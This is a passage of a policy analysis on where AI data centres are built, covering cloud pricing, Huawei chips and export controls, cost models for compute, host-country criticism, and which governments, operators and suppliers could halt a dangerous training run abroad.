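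Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) reports that the money comes from a surplus in the budget for the federal supercomputer, whose main components are expected to come from Nvidia or Google. Brazil is in effect paying an American and a Chinese supplier from the same budget. When President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced the campus in August, he said it was meant to avoid technological dependence on a single country, and the next day he said Brazil would depend on neither China nor the United States for AI. Earlier that month, he had told a meeting on digital sovereignty that Brazil was ready for the "AI era" but was not trying to compete with either country (Abrão (2026), in *Lula defende soberania digital*).

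Price is a big part of China's appeal. Folha compares what cloud companies charge for one terabyte of storage:

| Cloud company | Price per terabyte |
|---|---|
| Alibaba (global price) | $14.10 |
| Tencent | $24.00 |
| Microsoft | $32.60 |
| Huawei | $34.10 |
| Amazon | $40.50 |

For storage, Tencent charges about 40 percent less than Amazon, but Huawei, the Chinese company closest to the government, charges more than Microsoft. Storage needs no advanced chips, and the services differ in how well they protect against failures, so these prices are weak evidence of who could offer Brazil cheaper AI training.

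The chips themselves are less powerful than Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800, about four-fifths of the H100's. Huawei's September 2025 product plan schedules the Ascend 960, which would match the H100's TPP, for late 2027. Huawei makes up for the weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 384-chip system has about 1.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but draws nearly four times the electricity, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

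That penalty matters less in a country with cheap power. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the H100 in the earlier example uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour, and using 2.3 times as much adds only 11 cents to an hour that costs $2. The move away from CUDA is a bigger obstacle. Developers need to rewrite their software only once to run a few standard models in a government ministry, so Serpro is a much more natural customer for Huawei than a company that rents chips to hundreds of tenants.

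Few Chinese chips have been available for export. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. The UAE's preliminary understanding with Washington, by comparison, was for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Huawei planned to make several times more in 2026, but it does not publish how many it sends abroad, and demand in China is still strong enough that Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia. Serpro's negotiations suggest that Huawei can now spare enough chips for a government customer it cares about, but they are not evidence that it could supply a 500 MW campus.

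Buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also face a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using the chips could breach US export controls, because Huawei probably relied on American technology to make them. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project running on 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Brazil may be harder to intimidate, but if Serpro installs Ascends, it will run federal systems on hardware Washington considers suspect while the Brazilian government asks Washington for an Nvidia licence.

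China is offering developing countries a seat in a new international body as well as AI technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could be limited to a few countries and companies. He promised to share China's experience and products, especially with the Global South. A founding seat is attractive to governments that belong to none of the Western control regimes. But Li's proposal did not guarantee anyone chips, and China would be both the host and one of the two largest suppliers of AI, so developing countries could end up in another hierarchy.

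Playing suppliers against each other therefore works best as a threat. G42 won access to American chips by giving up Chinese hardware, which it could do only because it had some. A country has less to trade once it has chosen, but one that hesitates risks being punished. Bjorn Beam, a former CIA officer now at the consultancy Arcano Research, told Folha that business with China could cost Brazil American investment, and pointed to a $7 billion US financing package for minerals, energy and infrastructure in Argentina, a Pax Silica member. Brazil is large enough to keep both suppliers interested, but Paraguay would probably have to take whichever offer it got.

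### Criticism within the host countries

Domestic opponents doubt that data centres count as industrial development. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) sets out most of their case, although the institute supports data centres and its largest donor, Larry Ellison, founded the cloud company Oracle. The institute warns that data centres could become an extractive industry in countries with good power supplies and small AI sectors, such as Chile, Uruguay, Mexico and Egypt. Data centres employ few people once built, and most of the money comes from AI applications and is earned where customers use them.

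The $2 chip-hour from earlier illustrates this. The power company receives about 8 cents of it, or 4 percent. If the chip cost $25,000 and lasts four years, about 71 cents pays for the imported hardware. The data centre's owner keeps most of the rest after paying for the building and its staff. If the owner is foreign, the host is in effect still exporting electricity, and its main gain is whatever tax it collects.

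Governments often give up that tax too. They compete by offering lower rates, state guarantees and looser environmental rules, which the institute calls a race to the bottom. Subsidised power can be an especially poor deal. A data centre drawing 100 MW all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so each cent of subsidy per kilowatt-hour costs the public $8.8 million a year. With 100 permanent staff, a generous assumption for some sites, that would be $88,000 per job per year.

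Local people first notice the effects on water and electricity. The institute mentions protests in Uruguay and in the Mexican state of Querétaro, where data centres put pressure on water during droughts and on grids prone to blackouts. At Pecém the Anacé, an Indigenous people, have objected to the TikTok project for similar reasons. The institute also finds that other customers often have no right to buy electricity from new power stations built for data centres, so a village can live beside a wind farm and get no electricity from it. It lists Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand as countries already short of energy for their growing demand, despite their reputation for having power to spare.

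Officials can answer some of the objections to these data centres. Brazil's north-east sometimes has to switch off wind and solar farms because the lines to the big cities are full, and a data centre next to them can use power that would otherwise be wasted. Malaysia raised electricity charges for the largest users in July 2025. The state of Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet data-centre applications, and it rejected almost 30 percent in its first months. Governments with many applicants can be selective, at least while the boom lasts.

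Brazil's Redata scheme, as the government drafted it in September 2025, sets tougher terms. In return for relief from taxes on equipment, companies must use clean power, limit cooling water to 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour, offer at least 10 percent of their computing to the domestic market and invest 2 percent of the value of the equipment in Brazil's digital industry. The Tony Blair Institute gives similar advice, which is to reserve some capacity for local start-ups and universities, publish water and energy use, train local engineers and make investors pay for extra generation or grid upgrades. The reserved 10 percent is worth most if Brazilian firms have uses for it.

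Development agencies are cautious for that reason. The World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress encourages poorer countries to begin with "small AI", meaning cheap models that work on ordinary phones and computers, and emphasises connectivity, skills and local data as well as compute. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warns in *The Next Great Divergence* that AI may widen the gap between countries. Ereli cites the UNDP's finding that about 5 percent of people use AI in many low-income countries, against two-thirds or more in rich ones. A data centre campus full of foreign tenants does almost nothing to narrow that gap. A government that wants its hospitals and schools to use AI may do better to rent a modest amount of computing abroad and spend the rest of the money on electricity and teachers.

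The Tony Blair Institute recommends that countries wanting to host data centres agree on contract terms together, so that an investor who dislikes Uruguay's conditions cannot get better ones in Chile. Southeast Asia would be an obvious place to try this, since four neighbours there are on the same American list. But they compete for the same data centres, and when the rule came out, Singapore and Malaysia took their questions to Washington separately.

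## Does cheap power draw enough computing to matter?

Governments such as Kenya's and Brazil's are using cheap or plentiful electricity to attract data centres, on the assumption that computing goes where power costs least. If they are right, much of the world's compute will end up in countries outside the export-control coalition, and any plan to limit dangerous AI will have to account for them. If they are wrong, most host states will matter little to such plans and will have less bargaining power than they think.

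### The cost of an hour of computing

Anyone who rents out AI chips has to recover four costs:

hourly cost = hardware + building + finance + (power price × power draw × cooling overhead)

The owner buys the hardware and the building in advance and spreads their cost over the hours they will last. Finance is the interest on loans plus the return investors expect while their money is tied up. The cooling overhead is the site's total electricity use divided by the computers' use, so an overhead of 1.15 means cooling and other losses add 15 percent.

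This illustrative calculation uses the GB200, a module that combines two Nvidia AI processors with an ordinary processor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the same module in the financial model behind their Carnegie paper. Their figures imply that each module draws about 2 kW. They assume that a data centre uses 1.15 times as much power as its computing equipment, that the chips last four years and that the building lasts 15. The other inputs are round assumptions: $90,000 for a module with its share of the server and network, $11 million per megawatt for the building with its power and cooling equipment, and finance at 10 percent a year.

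| Cost per GB200-hour | Site paying 3 cents per kWh | Site paying 8 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $2.57 | $2.57 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Finance | $0.86 | $0.86 |
| Electricity (2.3 kW) | $0.07 | $0.18 |
| Total | $3.69 | $3.80 |

The site with cheap power saves about 11 cents an hour, or 3 percent. Even free electricity would save less than 5 percent. Hardware and the cost of financing it make up more than 85 percent of the total at both sites, and Nvidia charges roughly the same wherever the buyer is.

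Small increases in other costs easily cancel the saving from cheap power. If the cheap-power site pays 11.25 percent for its capital and its rival pays 10 percent, the site loses its advantage. A 10 percent import tax on the hardware would add 32 cents an hour, almost three times what the cheap power saves.

The price of electricity matters more as chips age and rent for less. Suppose an old H100, already paid off, rents for 50 cents an hour. With its server and cooling it draws about 1.7 kW, so a difference of five cents per kilowatt-hour is worth about 8 cents an hour, a sixth of the revenue. Countries with cheap power may therefore attract second-hand chips, much as Kazakhstan attracted cryptocurrency miners, even if the newest clusters go elsewhere.

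### Lokshin's model of trade in computing

In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, the World Bank economist Michael Lokshin (2026) examines this question for 85 countries, using what he says is the first formal trade model of compute. The model follows David Ricardo's idea that countries export what they can produce relatively cheaply. Each country makes computing from electricity, hardware and data-centre construction, and none can sell more than its capacity allows. Lokshin replaces subsidised electricity prices with prices that cover the cost of supply, because otherwise countries that subsidise power would look like efficient producers.

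Delay is the first of two frictions between the producer and the customer. Lokshin treats it as what economists call an iceberg cost, meaning that part of the value is lost in transit. It applies to inference but not to training. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal's round trip between Virginia and Fortaleza, in north-east Brazil, takes at least 60 milliseconds. Someone talking to a voice assistant may notice that on top of the model's response time, but it will not affect a program that spends an hour on a task. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) argues that delay is the main limit on how far inference can travel, whereas cost is the main limit for electricity.

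The other friction is a trust premium, which Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium. A buyer who doubts a country's courts, data laws or political loyalties acts as if its computing cost more. The premium is bilateral, so the same seller can face a high one from buyers in one country and a low one from buyers in another. In simplified form:

delivered price = production cost × delay factor × (1 + trust premium)

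A producer that is 15 percent cheaper than its rival loses the sale once the buyer's premium reaches about 18 percent, even if the delay costs nothing.

Lokshin finds that hardware makes up roughly 90 percent of the cost of a unit of computing, and that production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 percent. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers. When he adds the trust premiums, however, distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eliminates nearly all of their exports. Financing also puts developing countries at a disadvantage. If a local company there pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company, each hour on one processor costs it 29 cents more, about four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

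Among developing countries, Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign data-centre investment, though they are in the middle of the model's cost ranking. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest producer in the model, attracts almost none. It has 5 MW of data centres, enough power for some 2,200 GB200 modules.

The spread in production costs is the firmer of Lokshin's two main results, because it follows from the price of chips, and the example above gives a similar result. The loss of nearly all exports depends on the size of the trust premiums, which is much harder to measure. Some inputs are also rough. *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) lists his own estimates of installed capacity, limits on grid supply that he derived from electricity use and population, and grid-quality scores he assigned himself. He combined those scores with the World Bank's governance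 ratings, which also feed into the main table of inputs, so weak institutions may count against a country more than once.

### What could overturn the result

A government can pay the difference. On the figures above, a 100 MW site costs about $1.4 billion a year to own and run, so covering a 10 percent cost disadvantage would take about $140 million a year. Abu Dhabi can afford that indefinitely, but most poorer governments can't. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that high public debt leaves them little room for AI subsidies, and that they often measure the full cost of those subsidies poorly.

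Some buyers may also not share the distrust. Rich countries dominate the market today. They bought an estimated 84 percent of American cloud exports in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). But Chinese companies that cannot get enough of the best chips at home care little whether buyers in rich countries would trust a data centre operator in Johor. The November 2026 rule is meant to keep these companies out. If it works, Lokshin's result will become more accurate for Southeast Asia, because the customers who had been ignoring the premium will be gone.

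A foreign owner can bring its own reputation and cheap capital. A Brazilian bank that rents computing from Microsoft in Malaysia is mostly trusting Microsoft. The model's pessimistic result applies best to a Kyrgyz or Kenyan company trying to sell computing abroad under its own name. It is a much weaker guide to how many American data centres will be built in those countries, and the licensing exemption for American companies in the five listed countries makes it weaker still.

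The last possibility is that rich countries run out of power they can connect quickly. A buyer who would have to wait years to run chips in Virginia may accept a 15 percent premium.

### Carnegie's model: time matters more than power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the returns a large American company would get from a 100 MW data centre full of GB200s in each of ten countries. In their model, the company pays for the project out of its own profits, and returns are calculated over a 12-year life plus the value of the business at the end. They include construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes, revenue and the time until the chips start running.

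In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The authors then changed one input at a time:

| Change to the US site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opens one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate, so more cooling | $60 million |

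Delay is expensive because a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month when full. The model starts from an American power price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and treats the effect of a price change as proportional to its size, so a five-cent cut would add about $290 million. That offsets roughly five months of delay. A country with 3-cent power therefore loses to one with 8-cent power if its paperwork and power lines take half a year longer.

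The UAE ranks first and the United States second. India is fifth despite its low construction costs, but would be second if its projects opened a year sooner. The UAE's lead over the United States is 3.5 percent of the site's value, while a 5 percent rise in revenue would raise that value by 8.5 percent, so customers still matter more than location.

The two models differ less than they seem to. In both, chips are the main cost and cheap electricity makes little difference. Carnegie's model leaves out the trust premium and higher cost of capital that make exporters uncompetitive in Lokshin's, because its investor is a rich American company with cash in hand. Lokshin's model treats capacity as an upper limit and leaves out the queue of projects waiting for a connection. Carnegie's ten countries include only two of the twelve host states compared earlier, India and the UAE, so its model gives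 no estimate for Brazil, Malaysia or Kenya. Carnegie also warns that much of the relevant data is proprietary and that the trends are more reliable than any single figure.

### Five places where companies did or did not build

In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, location and quick grid connections mattered more than the power price. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, and a signal crosses the strait in well under a millisecond. In 2023 the national power company, Tenaga, began a fast track that promised data centres a high-voltage connection in about 12 months, down from three years or more. Johor's data-centre capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1,300 MW in 2024, counting sites under construction and planned. Companies kept coming after Malaysia raised its charges for large power users in 2025.

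Brazil has cheap clean power but has struggled to attract computing with it. The government has said that about 60 percent of the country's computing is done abroad, largely because taxes on imported equipment make Brazilian data centres expensive. The Redata scheme is meant to fix this, and the example above suggests that relief on hardware taxes will help far more than cheap wind power. TikTok's site at Pecém is in an export zone that already offers such relief, but the national grid operator at first refused to connect it, fearing that so large a load would destabilise the region's network.

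India's main attraction is its own customers. Since 2018 its central bank has required companies to store payment data in the country, which guarantees local data centres a market that foreign sites cannot serve. But building there is slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai, while OpenAI had the first 147 MW running in Abilene in 13 months.

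South Africa has the continent's largest data-centre market despite a power system that failed on more than 300 days in 2023. Data centres were built there because banks and cloud companies wanted computing near Johannesburg and paid for batteries and diesel. Teraco, the biggest operator, is now building a 120 MW solar plant in another province and sending the power to its sites over the public grid.

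Turkey's central bank kept its main interest rate at 50 percent for most of 2024, so a local company borrowing in lira could hardly pay for chips priced in dollars. But Turkish rules require banks to keep their main systems in the country. In November 2025 Google announced a $2 billion investment in Turkish cloud capacity with the phone company Turkcell, which fits Lokshin's point that foreign companies with cheap capital can build where local ones can't.

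Of the five, only Johor became a large exporter of computing, and it borders Singapore, a rich city that had run out of room. The other four mostly serve their own or neighbouring markets, apart from the planned TikTok site. This supports the two models on cheap electricity, though five cases chosen because they attracted attention can't settle the question.

### What could push companies out of the United States

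Delays in getting power from the American grid are the main reason to expect more data centres to be built abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a new power source took five years on average to connect in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. A new data centre in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, can wait up to seven years for power, compared with under three in Malaysia. Buyers of large transformers wait more than two years on average, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028.

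Local opposition is another obstacle to building data centres in the United States. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and county boards and city councils can refuse permits. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large campus linked to Amazon.

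Before going abroad, however, companies can turn to Texas, where grid connections are quicker, or install gas turbines on site, as xAI has done in Tennessee with about 460 MW. On-site power works poorly for the largest sites, but the US average in Carnegie's figures is still only two months behind the UAE. So far, the pressure seems mostly to move data centres between American states.

In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the most optimistic estimate of how much computing could move across borders. They simulated data-centre sites in 149 countries, with limits on power, water, fibre and land, and placed new capacity wherever it was cheapest to connect. They project that 10 to 15 percent of the world's data centres will still be waiting for a connection in 2030 if each country only expands its own grid. Moving the computing elsewhere could bring more than 95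 percent of that delayed capacity online and would cut construction costs by 44 to 47 percent.

That last figure doesn't contradict Lokshin, because the model's construction costs cover buildings, cooling and power equipment but not chips. In the example above, taking 45 percent off the building and its finance saves about 17 cents an hour, or less than 5 percent. The gain in time is much more valuable, but it goes mostly to other rich places. The preferred locations are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, and the study excludes regions where investors might not recover their money, which rules out some of the poorer hosts from the start.

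If AI data centres draw about 100,000 MW in 2030, as the Carnegie paper projects, and 10 to 15 percent of that relocates, 10,000 to 15,000 MW would move. If energy-rich developing countries got a tenth of the relocated capacity, they would gain roughly 1,000 to 1,500 MW, or 1 to 1.5 percent of the world total. This would add to the data centres they build for their own markets and for Chinese tenants. The one-tenth share is a guess, and it could be much higher if there is a long war in the Gulf or if many American towns refuse data centres.

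### One site can matter when the total does not

One percent of the world's compute is a small share for trade or industrial policy, but it may matter for safety, because a dangerous model can be trained on a single large enough cluster, given enough time. Armenia, which is rarely mentioned in debates about AI power, is installing 50,000 GPUs in a $4 billion project, according to Lokshin. If these are GB200-generation chips, they will draw less than 60 MW, about 0.06 percent of the world total projected for 2030. Even if they were no faster than H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's proposed safeguards, in roughly 3 to 11 weeks. They could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

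Whether that is alarming depends on how one measures danger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that the cost of the final training run for the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. At $3.69 per GB200 per hour, $1 billion pays for about 200,000 GB200s running for eight weeks, which would draw some 460 MW. Few sites planned in developing countries are that large, though the Abu Dhabi campus would be about ten times that size. A government concerned only with the most advanced models could therefore monitor a short list of sites.

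But training a model of a given ability gets cheaper each year. The same paper estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be reproduced in 2026 for under ten million, so that a determined state "can always build last year's model". Countries can also make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) finds that Brazil and Mexico could train large, usable models this way, though not frontier ones. If some level of ability is dangerous in itself, the number of sites that can reach it grows every year, even if no more data centres move abroad.

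*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argued that distance would not keep advanced training out of the global south, because training can tolerate network delay, and that data-protection laws might force companies to train in countries such as India. Three years later, most of the largest clusters are still in the United States, but the argument about distance holds.

Because of these economics, host states have less bargaining power than their governments hope, but a safety regime has more reason to include them than their share of compute suggests. Armenia would rank near the bottom by national compute, but a regime that looked at individual sites would need to know what was running in that single building.

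## Who controls a data centre on foreign soil?

If someone began a dangerous training run in that Armenian building, Armenian police could go in and stop it. American officials could not enter, but they might order the company running the chips to cut off the customer, or tell Nvidia to stop supplying the site. International law recognises a state's authority over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). A data centre can fall under both, so whether a supplier state needs the host's help depends on what each state can stop and how quickly.

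### The host state

Only the host country can lawfully use force at the site. Its police can enter the same day, and its courts can freeze the operator's bank accounts. Its grid company can disconnect the building in minutes, as Kazakhstan's did to cryptocurrency miners in 2022, but diesel generators would usually keep a large data centre running for a day or more.

A country's courts can put pressure on a foreign technology company that disobeys them. On 30 August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered the country's networks to block X, the social media company, which had closed its Brazilian office and ignored his orders. He also froze the local accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company with the same leading shareholder, and had money taken from both companies to pay X's fines. X complied, and Brazilians could use it again on 8 October. A foreign data centre owner is more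 exposed than X was, because its most valuable property is in the host country and hard to move.

Host countries more often lack information and laws than force. A police officer looking at a rack of servers cannot tell what they are computing. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that Malaysia, which has a huge data-centre industry, was only considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips in November 2026. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that Norway already makes operators register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. They suggest that a host could also require audits of algorithms and data before any training begins.

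If a host government takes control of a foreign company's operations, the company's home government can retaliate. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within a week China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of parts, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. A government that seized an American-run campus would likewise keep the machines but lose the staff, software support and future deliveries.

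### The operator and its home government

The nationality of the cloud company operating a data centre matters because the company can suspend a customer's account within minutes from another continent. No other party can act as fast without going to the site.

Home governments already use their companies to reach data abroad. In December 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The two sides were still in court in March 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. In June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee that American authorities would not obtain data stored in France, according to ciphertalk's blog post *Sovereign Compute*. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think that China's National Intelligence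 Law may have a similar reach.

A government can use sanctions to make a company stop serving someone. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off its email and other services within days. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them. Microsoft acted quickly even though the sanctions did not come from its home government, and India's courts gave Nayara an equally quick way to respond.

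The US president can also forbid American companies to deal with a named foreign customer, with immediate effect. Most US sanctions bind the foreign branches of American companies, but only a few programmes, mainly those on Iran and Cuba, also bind their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. Because data centres abroad often belong to such subsidiaries, the wording of the order can determine whether it applies to them.

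Export law gives Washington less control, because the November rule covers only customers from China and the other listed countries. If an Indian developer rented an American company's chips in Paraguay to train a dangerous model, Washington would probably have to sanction the developer before it could use export law to intervene.

Host countries can prepare for this. Since 1996 the EU has had a law forbidding European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort infrastructure into four tiers and effectively keep non-EU providers out of sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* A developing country could similarly reserve its ministries' computing for local operators, provided it had capable ones.

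### The chip supplier

A supplier's refusal can ruin a company that needs new parts every day. In April 2018 the United States barred its firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and within about three weeks ZTE announced it had stopped its main operations. A data centre is different because the chips it already has keep working.

How long they would last without repairs can be estimated from Meta's published account of training its Llama 3 model. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the company logged 148 faulty GPUs and 72 faults in the GPUs' main memory:

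(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent a year

Some of those faults probably cleared after a restart, so 9 percent is a high estimate of the share of chips an owner would lose. Even at that rate, three-quarters of a cluster would still be running after three years. Installed software would keep working too, though without security fixes or support for newer models.

US export law can also apply to repairs. Its General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from servicing or financing an item if they know someone has broken export rules with it. This would deter established repair companies, but an operator could strip some machines for parts or buy parts from smugglers.

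### The tenant

A tenant controls only its own work, but it can end that work at once by deleting the model or withholding the decryption keys. It can also move the work elsewhere. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the least portable kind of AI work because thousands of chips have to operate in step. This makes it hard to split a training run between distant sites, but developers save their progress regularly and can resume from a recent copy on any available cluster that is large enough.

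Closing one site may therefore only delay a determined tenant. The host can cut the network links before the copy leaves, but this works only if the tenant has no copy elsewhere. The operator can refuse to serve the tenant at its other sites, and a regime that shared the names of refused customers could stop the tenant from moving to a competing operator.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

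Washington's fastest power depends on American companies running the site, so it matters how often they run data centres abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt to find out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. In the spring and summer of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then read the sources themselves and searched by hand where it found nothing. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion.

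They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They started with a list of well-known firms sorted by the country of their headquarters, including Microsoft, Huawei and France's OVH. For each project, they then checked that the firm was operating the site and not just supplying money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
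|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, excluding Chinese firms | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share is large because American companies run the expensive projects. Chinese firms' projects outside China account for only 1 percent of the investment.

To estimate Washington's reach over the whole world's compute, Richardson and colleagues added an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States:

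0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

They describe the result as a rough first estimate of where the US government could claim authority. Whether a claim gives the government control depends on the company's cooperation, the government's power to enforce the claim and its agreements with the host country.

The 48 percent figure could be well off, partly because more than a third of the investment has no known operator. If American companies ran all of that third, their share would be 84 percent, and if they ran it in proportion to the rest, about 75 percent. The search question was about "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured projects that governments had publicised. The list of operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space to customers who bring their own machines. An American order could make Equinix cut a customer's power, but Equinix could not suspend an account on the customer's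 chips.

Investment is also a poor measure of compute. Richardson and colleagues mention bulk discounts and differences between countries in labour and shipping costs. A bigger problem is that some announced sums include the chips and others don't. On the assumptions used earlier for the cost of a GB200-hour, $1 billion buys about 20 MW of data centre filled with chips, or about 90 MW of building and power equipment alone. A project announced without chips may eventually hold a tenant's chips worth several times the reported sum.

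The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus and TikTok's plans for Pecém. Chinese companies announced $54 billion of foreign projects in 2025 alone, at least ten times what the review found for them outside China in all years combined.

The review gives a partial breakdown by host country:

- In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator. These were mainly in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East.
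- In eight countries, Chinese companies did. They were concentrated in Africa, for example Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in South Asia, for example Bangladesh.
- Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. The American share was usually larger, though Namibia's was evenly split.
- India, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan had large investments, over $10 billion in all or in each, with no identifiable operator from either country.

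Washington could therefore do much more through operators in Chile than in India, where it would have to rely on its control over the supply of chips. That control gives it wider reach, because every AI project whose GPUs Richardson and colleagues could identify used American designs.

Host countries also influenced the projects. About 12 percent of them had reported setbacks, usually because of politics or regulation in the host country or shortages of money, energy, skills or chips. The rate was 30 percent in Malaysia, 16 percent in Kenya and 10 percent in India. The count includes projects that failed to find customers, so it overstates how often governments obstructed them.

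### Compute North, Compute South and the Compute Desert

Lehdonvirta and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, argue that states can most easily enforce their authority over computing that physically happens in their territory. In October 2023 they used the websites and customer menus of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every cloud region the companies offered. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose by location. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries and noted which Nvidia chips each one offered. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

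Thirty countries had regions with GPUs. The researchers sorted the world by the best chip on offer:

| Category | Best chips in the public cloud | Countries | The twelve host states compared earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100, suited to training | 17 | India |
| Compute South | Only V100 (2017), suited mainly to running models | 13 | Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand |
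| Compute Desert | None | All others | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Paraguay, Qatar, UAE |

Only the United States and the Netherlands had H100s. China had more regions with GPUs than the United States (27 to 22), but mostly with older chips. On this reading, Malaysia could decide which AI systems ran on its soil but had little say over how companies developed them, and Kenya had no control over either.

The census counts regions, not chips, so a region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. Those gaps matter most in the Gulf, where the UAE was in the census's "Desert" category in 2023 and now has plans for one of the largest data centre campuses in the world.

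The same team repeated the exercise in 2025, adding three European companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the team found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, although Argentina, Chile and Peru had V100s in 2023. Presumably the researchers no longer counted chips that old.

American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 of the regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere, or more than 57 percent. That is a little above Richardson and colleagues' 48 percent, as one would expect from a census that leaves out small local cloud companies.

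### An American operator in Bangkok

The two studies suggest opposite answers. The Oxford categories imply that a country controls the computing on its territory, while the review of 775 projects implies that the operator's government has a strong claim to it. Thailand is a fair test of the two answers. In 2025 Amazon became the first big American cloud company to open a public cloud region there, according to S&P Global (2026), three years after Alibaba. The November exemption for US-headquartered firms may bring in more American companies, since it could give them an advantage over other operators, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

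Either the US or the Thai government can have Amazon cut off a customer in Bangkok if the other government has no view. Amazon can close the account at the US government's request before Thai officials hear about it. A Thai court can order Amazon's local company to close it, and Amazon would have good reason to obey.

Either government can stop the computing, even if the other wants it to continue. This suits a regime meant to halt dangerous training, because only one government has to act. It suits Thailand's AI industry much less, since a dispute in Washington could cut off the computing a Thai hospital relies on.

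If a data centre is in Thailand, the supplier state needs the Thai government's permission to send in inspectors, and only Thai police can seize the customer's documents or arrest its staff. If relations broke down, Thailand could take the servers, wipe them and run them with freely available software. It would have trouble reading customers' encrypted data, but it could still use the chips to train models.

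### A state-owned operator in Riyadh

Suppose that Humain, the Saudi AI company, uses the chips Washington approved in November 2025 to train a model that an international regime forbids. The crown prince chairs Humain, and the state investment fund that owns it also controls the main electricity company. The police and courts answer to the same government. The Saudi state therefore owns Humain and also holds all the powers that a foreign government might hope to see used against it.

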